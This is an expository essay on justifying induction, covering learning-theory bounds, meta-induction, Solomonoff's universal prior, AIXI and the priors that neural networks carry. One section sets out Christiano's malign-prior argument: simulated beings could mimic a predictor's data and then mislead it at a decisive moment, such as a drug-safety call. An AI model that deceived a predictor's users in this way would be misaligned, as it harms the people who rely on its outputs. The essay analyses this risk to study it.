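| 1/2 | 0.014 |
| 2^−100 | 0.060 |
| 2^−1,000 | 0.187 |
| 2^−10,000 | 0.589 |

For a weight of 2^−100, the margin is √((69.3 + 3.0)/20,000) ≈ 0.06. If a rule with this weight misclassifies 3% of the training messages, the bound puts its true error at no more than about 9%. The margin is small despite the tiny prior weight because it depends on the weight's logarithm. The bound in the last row is useless, because tossing a coin would give an error of 0.5. A rule with that weight would need about 960,000 messages to bring its margin down to 0.06.

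The weights must be fixed before the learner sees the data, or it could give a weight of 1/2 to whichever rule happened to fit. Apart from this, the choice of weights is free. Two learners with quite different weights can both apply the bound, and if each chooses a rule whose true error is at most 9%, the two rules will disagree on at most 18% of new messages.

Different priors led to a sharper disagreement in the grue case, but they cannot do so here because the bound assumes a fixed source. Suppose all the training messages date from before 2027, and one learner's rule sorts messages correctly until the end of 2026 and gets every later one wrong. This rule has a low true error if the source only produces messages from before 2027. Later messages come from a different source, so the bound does not apply to them.

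PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, extend this result from single rules to probability distributions over rules. The learner outputs a distribution ρ and classifies each message with a rule drawn at random from it. The bound replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from the prior, which measures how much learning has changed the distribution. If ρ puts all its probability on one rule h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)).

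Spreading the probability over many rules can make the margin smaller. Suppose many rules fit well, each with a prior weight of 2^−100, and their total weight is 2^−10. If ρ covers all of them equally, the divergence is ln(2^10), or about 6.9, and the margin is about 0.022 instead of 0.06. This assumes that the learner chose a good value for a constant in the bound before seeing the data. The bound applies to any ρ, so the learner need not arrive at ρ by conditionalisation.

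### Regret against the members of a mixture

Unlike the bounds above, a bound on regret needs no fixed source of data. Suppose an agent has a list of rival predictors and gives rival i a prior weight of w_i. Let ν_i(x) be the probability that rival i gives to a whole sequence of observations x. The agent predicts with the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w_i × ν_i(x)

No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w_i × ν_i(x). A predictor's total log loss on x is −log of the probability it gives to x, because the probabilities of successive observations multiply. Taking −log of both sides therefore gives

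loss of the mixture ≤ loss of rival i + log(1/w_i)

As Sterkenburg stresses, this holds for each rival on every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. With a million equally weighted rivals, the agent's total regret against the best of them never exceeds about 20 bits, however long the sequence, so its average regret per prediction shrinks to zero.

An agent that cannot decide whether to count green emeralds or grue ones could mix the two methods, with a weight of 1/2 on each. After 100 green emeralds, both methods have done equally well, so the mixture gives green a probability of 1/2 for emerald 101. If that emerald is green, the mixture loses 1 bit and the method that counts green loses 0.014 bits. The weights are then 101 to 1, and the mixture gives the next emerald a probability of about 0.98 of being green. If emerald 101 is blue instead, the mixture shifts to the other method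 just as quickly. Its regret against either method never exceeds 1 bit, but it favours neither colour for emerald 101, where the two methods first disagree.

The bound also depends on log loss, which lets an agent hedge. Suppose the agent must instead say "green" or "blue" and loses a point for each mistake. Ebtekar and colleagues note that some sequence will make it wrong every time, although one of the two constant answers, "always green" or "always blue", would be right at least half the time. If the agent can hedge by choosing its answers at random, known methods keep its expected average regret shrinking to zero against any finite list of rivals, although its total regret may grow.

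### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses bounds of this kind to defend induction. He starts from Reichenbach's hope of showing that induction succeeds if any method does. But a clairvoyant might predict the future without using the past, and so beat anyone who extrapolates from observed frequencies. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* recounts Reichenbach's answer that an inductivist could notice the clairvoyant's success and apply induction to it. However, Bakshi (2025) observes in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* that Reichenbach gave no argument that this strategy could be carried out.

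Regret bounds provide one. Schurz's meta-inductivist keeps a record of how well each accessible method has predicted, and gives more weight to the methods that have done better. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In every possible world, the meta-inductivist does about as well in the long run as the best accessible method.
2. Someone who has to make predictions, and does not know which method will work, therefore has good reason to use meta-induction.
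3. So far, scientific induction has predicted much better than its rivals.
4. Meta-induction therefore recommends relying on scientific induction now.

The first step is a theorem that does not assume the future resembles the past. The third step is empirical, but it is not circular, because the first two steps already give a reason to rely on track records. *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2019) concludes that the argument comes "remarkably close" to an actual justification of induction. One of its qualifications is that the argument must assume there is something like a single scientific method with a better record than the alternatives. A believer in prophecy may dispute that record.

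The more basic objection is that a method can do as well as its accessible rivals and still do badly. Suppose there are only two methods. One always gives green a probability of 0.9, the other always gives it 0.1, and the emeralds alternate between green and blue. Both methods lose about 1.74 bits per emerald on average, and so does an equal mixture of them. The mixture has no regret in the long run, yet it does worse than always giving green a probability of 1/2, which loses 1 bit per emerald. A method that learned the alternating pattern would soon lose almost nothing, but the mixture does not include such a method.

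Schurz can reply that nobody can reasonably be asked to use a method they don't have. This is a fair answer if the question is which method to choose, and his argument is stronger than Reichenbach's on that question. But it does not give a reason to expect the chosen method to succeed. The list of accessible methods also changes as people invent new ones. In a companion paper on what he calls the pool of strategies, Sterkenburg argues that Schurz therefore needs a form of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool. (Ebtekar and colleagues define accessibility by what short programs could compute from an agent's existing information, which they call its information vantage point.)

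Wolpert objected that his theorems must apply to meta-induction too. Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the theorems give every sequence the same weight, even in versions that seem not to, because they take unweighted sums or averages. We can also see directly that the theorems are compatible with the regret bound for meta-induction. If we score each prediction by the probability it gave to the wrong colour, every predictor averages 1/2 over all sequences. A meta-inductivist that does much better than guessing on a few regular sequences must therefore do worse than guessing on others. The regret bound limits how much worse, so the large gains on regular sequences are offset by small losses on very many irregular ones.

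### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the no-free-lunch theorems threaten learning theory only if we picture a learning algorithm as taking data and returning a conclusion. Many standard algorithms need a second input, a model, which may be a class of rules or a prior. The user has to supply this model each time, and it contains the bias. We can then ask how well the algorithm does relative to that model.

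The simplest example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in a class with the fewest mistakes on the training data. For a finite class, its expected true error exceeds that of the best rule by at most

√( ln(number of rules) / (2m) )

With a million rules and 10,000 messages, this is about 0.026. An algorithm that picks the rule with the most mistakes comes equally close to the worst rule in the class. Similarly, cross-validation approaches the best of the algorithms it compares, and anti-cross-validation approaches the worst. Someone with reason to think the class contains a good rule therefore has reason to prefer the first algorithm in each pair.

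Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that these algorithms have a bias of their own, because they rely on the assumption that past success is not misleading. But they say this assumption is already part of the problem the algorithms are meant to solve, in which all the data come from one fixed source. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies the same reading to simplicity. Any class of rules, however simple, is a bad choice in some situations, so simplicity has no absolute justification, but the justification relative to the class remains.

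This is a convincing account of why some algorithms are better than others, though it leaves the choice of model open. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect it with the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every induction relies on some assumption, but inductions need not all rely on the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. An engineer can therefore defend the model for a spam filter with facts about email, much as Norton would. This defence risks the same regress, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that demanding a complete justification leads back to Hume's problem.

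They also note that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning. The user of a neural network chooses an architecture and a training method, which together produce a preference among rules that is not written down anywhere. The class of all functions the network could compute cannot replace a statement of that preference, because large networks can fit even random labels, and the uniform convergence bound for such a flexible class is too weak to be useful.

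## Universal priors over computer programs

The value of a guarantee relative to a class depends on the class, which someone has to choose. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed the class of all processes that a computer program could generate, which seemed to leave out nothing of interest. An agent with his prior can learn any pattern that follows a computable rule, including one in which emeralds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are green and the rest are blue. No agent that looks back only a fixed number of emeralds can learn that pattern.

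### Random programs

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given a suitable translation program. Solomonoff's prior, in the form Leonid Levin gave it around 1970, uses a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one symbol at a time, without erasing any.

Suppose that a fair coin decides each bit of the program. A particular string of 20 bits then comes up with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

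M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

The sum covers every program p that makes the machine write x, and |p| is the number of bits in p. (We count only the bits that the machine needs in order to complete x.) Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs contribute most. The agent then predicts by conditionalisation:

P(next is green | x) = M(x followed by green) / M(x)

Suppose that on some machine a 20-bit program produces the square-number pattern, while a 12-bit program copies to the output whatever bits come after it, and ignore all other programs. The copying program can produce any sequence, but it needs one more bit for each emerald. After eight emeralds it needs 12 + 8 = 20 bits, so the two programs have equal weight. The pattern program predicts that emerald 9 will be green and the copying program gives each colour a probability of 1/2, so the agent gives green a probability of 3/4.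 After 20 emeralds the copying program needs 32 bits. The pattern program now has 4,096 times its weight, and the agent gives the next colour in the pattern a probability above 0.999.

Some programs write a few symbols and then run for ever without writing another, so the probabilities of the two possible continuations of x can add up to less than the probability of x. Mathematicians call such a prior a semi-measure. Solomonoff also described a way to rescale the probabilities so that those of the two continuations add up to exactly the probability of x.

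### Solomonoff's error bound

The prior is also a mixture that gives each computable process μ a weight of about 2^−K(μ). Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities.

Suppose that μ generates the data. By the mixture regret bound, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows μ by at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. The expected extra loss on each prediction is at least twice the squared difference between the agent's probability and the true one, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. Dividing by two gives a bound on the total expected squared error over an endless sequence:

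Σ E[(M(green | x) − μ(green | x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

up to a constant that depends on the machine. The sum has one term for each prediction, and x stands for the emeralds so far. Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the bound with this factor of a half. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds up the errors for both colours, which doubles it.

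For a process with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is 0.347 × 100, or about 35. An error of 0.1 in a probability contributes 0.01 to the total, so the agent can expect to be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 predictions, and by 0.5 or more on at most about 139. If the process is deterministic, the agent loses at least one bit each time it gives the colour that actually comes next a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most about 100 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states the general result that the number of errors is of the order of the sequence's complexity.

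Random processes are harder to predict, because even a predictor that uses μ itself keeps making mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that the number of extra mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes grows only in proportion to the square root of the number made by the predictor that uses μ.

These results are strong for an agent that starts with no data, but they assume realisability, since μ must be computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not bound by the computability restrictions that statisticians face. The regret bound does not need this assumption if we read the programs on the list as rival predictors rather than as hypotheses about the world. If every method that anyone could use is a computer program, the agent will do about as well as the best of them. This would be the method Reichenbach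 wanted, one that succeeds if any method does, provided that the agent can actually use this method.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

It cannot, at least if using a method means computing its predictions. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as an objection to Carnap. He held that an adequate inductive method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable. No method can do both:

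1. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence of ravens to defeat it, one bird at a time.
2. At each step, compute the probability that the predictor gives to black. If it is above 1/2, make the next raven white. Otherwise make it black.
3. This is a computable rule, because the predictor is computable, so the sequence is a computable pattern.
4. The predictor never gives the next raven's actual colour a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern.

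The recipe defeats Laplace's rule with a sequence that alternates between black and white ravens. The rule starts by giving black a probability of 1/2, so the first raven is black. It then gives black 2/3, so the second is white. This brings the probability of black back to 1/2, so the third is black.

We could mix Laplace's rule with a predictor that gets this sequence right, and the mixture would soon learn to alternate. But the mixture is computable too, so the same method produces a new sequence on which it fails, and therefore no computable mixture can include every computable predictor.

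Carnap replied that he wanted to extrapolate only laws in which each case depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam's example was a law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. This reply seems too convenient, because people can notice such patterns, and a method that could never learn them would be worse than people are.

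Putnam also thought that the problem was peculiar to methods like Carnap's. A scientist could instead wait for people to propose hypotheses and always use the earliest proposal that fits the data. If the true hypothesis is computable and someone eventually proposes it, this scientist will settle on it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, follows Kelly, Juhl and Glymour in replying that this success depends on the supply of hypotheses. No computer can produce a list that contains all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. If Putnam's scientist may get such a list from an outside source, so may a Bayesian, who will then also learn the truth.

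Computability can also limit a Bayesian's confidence. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* proves that if some computable learner can extrapolate every pattern in a class by predicting the next symbol, then so can some computable Bayesian. But this Bayesian will not in general become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees, even though we would expect that of a successful learner.

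### Computable in the limit

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it is not computable. However, we can approximate the prior probability M(x) of a sequence x. We run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add 2^−|p| whenever a program p produces x. The total rises towards M(x). Levin's version of the theory therefore enlarges the class of hypotheses to all the semi-measures that we can approximate from below in this way. A computer can list these semi-measures, and some of them give positive weight to every other member of the class. Solomonoff's prior is one of these, so it seems to be a universal method that belongs to its own class.

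But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, so our estimate of it can fall as well as rise. Suppose that after an hour we have found programs with a total weight of 0.010 that produce x, and that those continuing with green have a weight of 0.008. Our estimate for green is 0.8. In the next hour we find further programs with a total weight of 0.006 that produce x and continue with blue. The total for x is now 0.016 and the total for green is still 0.008, so the estimate for green falls to 0.5. The estimates converge, but we never know how close the current estimate is to the limit. Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that such a predictor is computable only in the limit.

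Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that uses Putnam's own construction. Suppose we could approximate the predictions from below. We show the predictor green emeralds until we can confirm that it gives another green one a probability of more than 1/2, which must happen eventually because "green for ever" is a computable pattern. We then show it a blue emerald, return to green ones, and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor goes wrong on it infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence.

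Allowing all predictors that are computable in the limit still does not yield a universal one, because for each candidate there is a diagonal sequence, itself computable only in the limit, that defeats it. Sterkenburg shows that no higher level of computability contains a predictor that is universal for that level either.

In practice, an agent has to stop calculating and act. If it follows a computable rule for when to stop, the calculation and the rule together form a computable method, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, and his argument seems decisive if a method has to be one that could in principle be carried out.

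### Which universal machine

Solomonoff's prior is a family of priors, one for each universal machine. Its defenders usually say that the choice of machine hardly matters, because universal machines can imitate one another. If a c-bit program makes machine V imitate machine U, then the shortest program for any sequence is at most c bits longer on V than on U. People often summarise this result, the invariance theorem, by saying that complexity is independent of the machine up to a constant.

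Even a small constant can reverse a prediction. Suppose machine V reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, V outputs 100 greens followed by blues forever. If the bit is 1, V runs the rest as a program for U. Every program for U therefore runs on V with one extra bit, so the error bound rises by at most 0.35. But half of V's prior weight is on "100 green, then blue". If the probability of 100 green emeralds is 1/1,000 under U, it is 1/2 + 1/2,000 under V, and after 100 green emeralds the probability under V that the next one is blue is about 0.999.

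If emerald 101 is green, the built-in program is ruled out and V's predictions match U's from then on. To make the influence last, we can build in a whole predictor and make programs for U begin with a long string of 1s. For any computable predictor that gives every finite sequence some positive probability, and any number of observations fixed in advance, some universal prior agrees with the predictor as closely as we like on all of those observations. That number is also a constant, but it may be far larger than the amount of data the agent will ever see.

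Two universal priors agree in the long run if the data come from a computable process, since both converge to the true chances with probability 1. But Sterkenburg adds that for any two of them, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge. He also reports Neth's dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff's prior, who answer worries about computability by pointing to computable approximations and worries about the choice of machine by pointing to convergence. Two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so defenders can't combine the two answers.

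In this theory, all universal machines are equally good, because they all learn every computable process. Most people would agree that V is contrived, and perhaps we should use an ordinary machine instead. But an argument for preferring ordinary machines would be an argument for a particular inductive bias, and someone who classifies emeralds as grue might have different ideas about which machines are ordinary.

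### Dominance and simplicity

Solomonoff's prior favours sequences that short programs can produce, which makes it look like a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg argues that the preference for simplicity does not explain the prior's success.

The convergence proof uses dominance, the same property that gives the mixture regret bound. Dominance means that M(x) is never less than some fixed fraction of μ(x). Any mixture that gives μ a positive weight has this property, whether the weight reflects the length of a program or something else. Sterkenburg also proves that several constructions lead to exactly the same family of priors. For example, we could toss a biased coin for each bit of the program instead of a fair one, and then a program's probability would no longer depend only on its length. We could also skip the programs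 and directly choose computable weights for Levin's semi-measures. Every prior in the family can be described in terms of short programs, but it can also be described in other ways.

Dominance only ensures that the agent learns eventually, whereas simplicity affects how fast. The total error depends on the weight of the true process, so an agent that gives simple processes more weight learns them sooner. But it learns other processes later, and an agent with different weights would learn those faster. To show that the first agent's weights are better, we would need to know that the actual process is likely to be simple by the standard of the chosen machine, which is the kind of assumption the theory was supposed to replace.

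Simplicity is also a weaker constraint than it appears, because any prior can be interpreted as a preference for short descriptions. Given a prior P, we can design a code that describes each sequence x in about log(1/P(x)) bits, so the most probable sequences have the shortest descriptions.

### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity in this sense can mean almost anything. They prefer to ask how accessible a method is from the learner's information vantage point, which is everything the learner already has. Someone with an internet connection can obtain the text of *Hamlet* with a one-line command, while someone who has memorised the play needs only its title.

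The string q represents the vantage point, and every program can read it. For an AI system, q might include the system's code, stored files and a copy of the World Wide Web. The new prior, M_q(x), is the probability that a random program with access to q produces x. If the learner has a Python interpreter, a program can call it with a short instruction, so the choice of underlying machine matters less.

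Now consider a rival predictor whose complete code, including any data inside it, is p. The theorem states that on every finite sequence x,

loss of M_q − loss of rival ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant

where the constant depends only on the reference machine, and

I_q(p : x) = log( M_pq(x) / M_q(x) )

Here M_pq is the prior of a learner that can read p as well as q. I_q(p : x) therefore measures how much the learner's probability for the data x would rise if it could also read the rival's code, p. The proof uses the fact that a learner that can read p can also run it, so M_pq(x) is at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x. Taking logarithms gives the result.

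Suppose the next 1,000 emeralds have no pattern, and a rival has their colours written into its code. It can beat the learner by about 1,000 bits, which is consistent with the theorem because its code contains 1,000 bits of information about the data. Another rival's code contains a million random bits that have nothing to do with emeralds. A bound based on code length would allow the learner to lose by a million bits, but the information this code contains about the data, I_q(p : x), is close to zero, so the rival can hardly beat the learner. A second theorem shows that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to generate a code p that contains much more information about the data than the program's own length.

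This improves on the usual bound. It explains why a learner need not worry about losing to a clairvoyant, and why a learner with good textbooks should use them. But the guarantee is still comparative, and Ebtekar and colleagues say they "cannot be sure" that M_q will predict accurately.

The theorem also guarantees little about any single prediction. A learner that gives the actual colour of emerald 101 a probability of 1/1,000 loses about 10 bits on it. The theorem allows this loss if a rival's code contains 10 bits of relevant information, or if the constant is that large. It does not show that what the learner already knows is relevant to what it has not yet seen. If all the learner's books described stones as grue or bleen, programs that extrapolate grue would be shorter than they are for us.

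There is a further problem with appealing to accessibility. The reason for ignoring a clairvoyant rival is that the learner could never use it, but the learner could never use M_q either, since it is incomputable. Any computable substitute has a rival with a short program, which predicts the opposite with high confidence, and on some sequence the substitute's regret against this rival grows without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this and offer M_q as an ideal for learners with unlimited computation. They leave open how close a learner with limited computation can come. (Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor.)

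### Agents that choose what they see

Nothing the agent did in these examples affected which emeralds it saw. An agent whose actions affect what it sees may never see the evidence that would correct it. The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined by combining Solomonoff's prior with rewards. AIXI gives weight to every environment that a program could simulate and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* shows that this kind of agent can be suboptimal when it has to act as well as predict.

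In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any universal prior ξ and any computable policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. They then define an environment ν that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is zero for ever. The new prior is

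ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives positive weight to everything that ξ did, so it is a universal prior too.

Suppose an agent can take the left or the right path each morning, with rewards scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. The policy is always to go left, which earns 0.1, and ε is 0.01. The prior favours ν over ξ by 100 to 1. As long as the agent goes left, the two predict the same observations, so the ratio is still 100 to 1 after a thousand mornings. The agent expects to earn at most 1/101, or about 0.01, by going right, because it believes it would almost certainly end up in hell. So it always goes left, even if the right path would earn it 1.

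The agent could refute ν by taking the right path once, but its prior gives it a good reason not to. Solomonoff's bound does not prevent this, because the agent may predict what it actually sees very well throughout. The agent gives up the policy only if it comes to expect almost no reward from it. A later version of the theorem, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a separate hell for each environment and therefore also covers classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

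Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal under some universal prior. They conclude that AIXI has no invariance theorem. A predictor eventually recovers from a bad choice of machine if the data come from a computable process, but an agent that acts may keep its initial bias indefinitely.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter mention adding an exploration component or making the agent optimistic about what it has not tried. A contributor to the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls to make it try various actions. These remedies work if the agent can survive its mistakes. If one of the paths leads over a cliff, an agent that tries everything will go over it, and the prior that kept it on the left path would have been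 better.

### Christiano's malign-prior argument

An agent that only predicts can also come to harm, because Solomonoff's bound limits how many errors it makes but not how much harm each one does. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior might lead to errors exactly where they do the most damage.

His argument starts from the fact that Solomonoff's prior counts a program's length but ignores how long it takes to run. A short program could therefore simulate an entire universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve there. If they worked out that agents elsewhere use a universal prior to make important decisions, they would have a reason to influence those decisions. They could make some easily located part of their universe reproduce the data that such an agent is seeing, then depart from it at a moment they chose. The program that simulates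 them would be a hypothesis in the agent's prior, and it would have predicted the data very accurately up to that moment.

Suppose that this program has ten times the prior weight of the program that describes the real source of the data, which requires it to be only about 3.3 bits shorter. The two programs agree until the observation that matters, where the agent gives the false prediction a probability of 10/11. When the agent sees the true outcome, it loses log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and the malign program is ruled out. This loss is well within the bound for a process with a complexity of 100 bits. But if the prediction was about whether a new drug is safe, the agent may already have approved a dangerous drug. This is the grue problem again, except that someone has chosen the switching point because of what depends on it.

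The dispute is mainly about which program would be shorter. The honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and then pick out one stream of data within it, such as the readings of a particular sensor, which could take many bits. In Christiano's view, the simulated beings can save some of those bits by concentrating on the streams that matter most to important decisions. A critic can reply that these beings have to guess which universal machine the agent uses, know enough about our universe to predict it well, and divide their influence among all the agents they might want to mislead, which reduces the weight behind each attempt.

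Background information might help the honest program, because an agent that already has detailed records of the sensor can pick out that program with a short instruction. The simulated beings could use the same records, though, so it is unclear which gains more. Penalising running time would be a more direct remedy, since simulating a civilisation takes an enormous amount of computation. But this changes the prior and also counts against honest explanations that take a long time to compute.

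Nobody can calculate the lengths of these programs, and choosing a different machine could reverse the comparison. Christiano's argument shows that the error bound is compatible with a disastrous mistake, so the bound does not guarantee safety. It is much less clear that the mistake is likely. If the malign programs together had a thousandth of the honest program's weight, the agent would give the false prediction a probability of about 0.001, and it would come to harm only in decisions where a risk that small changes what it does.

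## The prior set by a neural network's architecture and training method

Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, but we can sample the prior of a small neural network by repeatedly setting its weights at random and recording which function it computes. Even if the weights are drawn from a uniform distribution, some functions appear far more often than others.

### From weights to functions

A network consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes on a result that depends on the total. Consider a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

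w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. Let each of the adjustable numbers w₁, w₂ and b be −1, 0 or 1. That makes 27 settings, and we can give each the same probability. The 16 possible functions then get very unequal shares.

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) | 1 |
| Ten others, including OR | 1 each |
| Three others, including XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) | none |

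Suppose an agent with this prior sees the output 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Of the thirteen weight settings that fit these observations, twelve compute "always 0" and one computes AND, so the agent gives 0 a probability of 12/13 for the remaining input, (1, 1). An agent that gave all 16 functions equal probability would still give it 1/2. A prior that is symmetric over weights can therefore let an agent learn about unseen inputs, unlike one that is symmetric over functions. But if the true function is AND, these observations make the agent more confident in the wrong output for (1, 1).

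The unit's inductive bias is partly a preference, since it gives constant functions a higher prior than AND, and partly a restriction. If the agent observes the output 1 for the same three inputs, every setting that fits predicts 1 for (1, 1), because the function that matches these outputs but gives 0 for (1, 1) has a prior of zero.

Larger networks exclude fewer functions and have more redundancy, meaning that more weight settings produce the same function. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 40 units can be arranged in about 8 × 10^47 orders. This alone does little to favour simple functions, because it multiplies the number of settings for almost every function by the same factor. Idle units add redundancy more selectively. If a unit's output doesn't affect later layers, its incoming weights can take any values,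 and a function that needs few units leaves many idle.

### Experiments with Boolean functions

In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues sampled networks with random weights, seven binary inputs, two intermediate layers of 40 units and one binary output. Some functions came up many times. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) such strings. If random weights produced every string equally often, a billion samples would almost certainly contain no repeats.

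The experimenters measured a function's complexity by how much Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, could shorten its string. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the probabilities of functions varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased.

Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez and others extended the experiment in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They trained networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. They also estimated the prior by sampling random weights, and combined it with how well functions of each complexity fit the training data. This Bayesian calculation predicted quite accurately which functions the trained networks would compute.

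Their explanation is that two exponentials balance. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner with no preference would nearly always pick a complex one. If each function's prior weight falls as 2^−K, the two exponentials cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. If the weight fell slightly more slowly, as 2^−0.9K, functions of complexity 110 would together outweigh those of complexity 10 by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand.

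Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by starting with larger random weights. In a deep network, large weights can amplify a small change in the input from layer to layer until two similar inputs give unrelated outputs, which physicists call chaotic behaviour. These networks could still fit the training half, but they generalised worse. The class of functions the network could compute had barely changed, so a restriction on that class cannot explain the difference.

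This is good evidence that the starting distribution matters, at least in small networks. But the result also depends on the target functions, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no prior helps on average over all 2^128 functions.

### Gradient descent and random sampling

In practice, people usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by drawing weights at random until one setting fits. SGD repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a few examples. It might add its own bias towards some of the functions that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues note, for instance, that in linear regression with more adjustable weights than examples, SGD provably finds the solution with the smallest weights.

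Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be compared with "guess and check", which repeatedly draws random weights from the starting distribution until they fit all the training labels. This amounts to conditionalisation, since it samples from the prior after ruling out every function that contradicts the data. If SGD generalises no better than guess and check, its own bias adds little to the prior set by the architecture and initialisation.

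In 2021 Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD arrived at particular functions with the probability of getting those functions by Bayesian sampling, and found a strong correlation. Pakman and colleagues caution that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues then proposed the "volume hypothesis", that networks that generalise well take up much more of the space of weights that fit the training data than networks that generalise badly, which would explain why SGD finds them.

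Later experiments gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that guess and check generalised worse than SGD, and traced Chiang's contrary results to choices of initialisation and loss scaling. Yang and colleagues, using methods from molecular simulation, found that in many models the most common test performance among networks with low training loss was about as good as that of carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one of their examples, this stopped being true for wide enough networks.

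Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two groups had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples with two possible labels. If all functions were equally likely, a random guess would fit 32 such labels about once in four billion tries. With 600 examples and ten labels, the chance would be 10^−600. A network's uneven prior improves these odds, but guess and check still quickly becomes infeasible as the number of examples grows.

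To study the middle ground, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy without listing them. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and tends to reject moves towards combinations it has already visited often. It adjusts its estimates until it visits all combinations about equally often, and the final estimates show how common each combination is. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1, so it had about 10^22,866 possible settings. The tasks were to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing from 30, 300 or 600 examples.

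The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which is consistent with both sets of earlier results. Many poor functions fit the data when there are only three pictures of each digit, so it matters how the learner chooses among them. Sixty pictures of each digit rule out more of these functions.

Two learners with different priors will also perform more alike as evidence accumulates, for reasons Blackwell and Dubins's theorem makes precise, so the shrinking gap does not show that SGD and random sampling are biased towards the same functions. The experiment used binary weights and training sets far smaller than those of practical systems. It supports the view that architecture accounts for much of a network's generalisation once there is a fair amount of data, but it leaves open what SGD adds in large networks.

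Pakman and colleagues also criticise the volume hypothesis as an explanation. Whether a function generalises depends on cases outside the training set, so saying that good solutions occupy a large volume nearly restates what needs explaining. By contrast, the prior weight of simple functions is a property of the learner, and experimenters can measure it before choosing a task.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

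Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that random sampling generalises well if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. The main step is to count the ways a wide network can compute a narrow network's function.

Suppose both networks have D layers, with W units per layer in the wide one and w in the narrow one. We choose w units in each layer of the wide network to copy the narrow one. Each of these units has W incoming weights from the layer below. The weights from other copying units must match the narrow network, and the rest must be zero so that the remaining units don't influence the copy. This fixes about wW weights per layer, and the other W² − wW can take any values.

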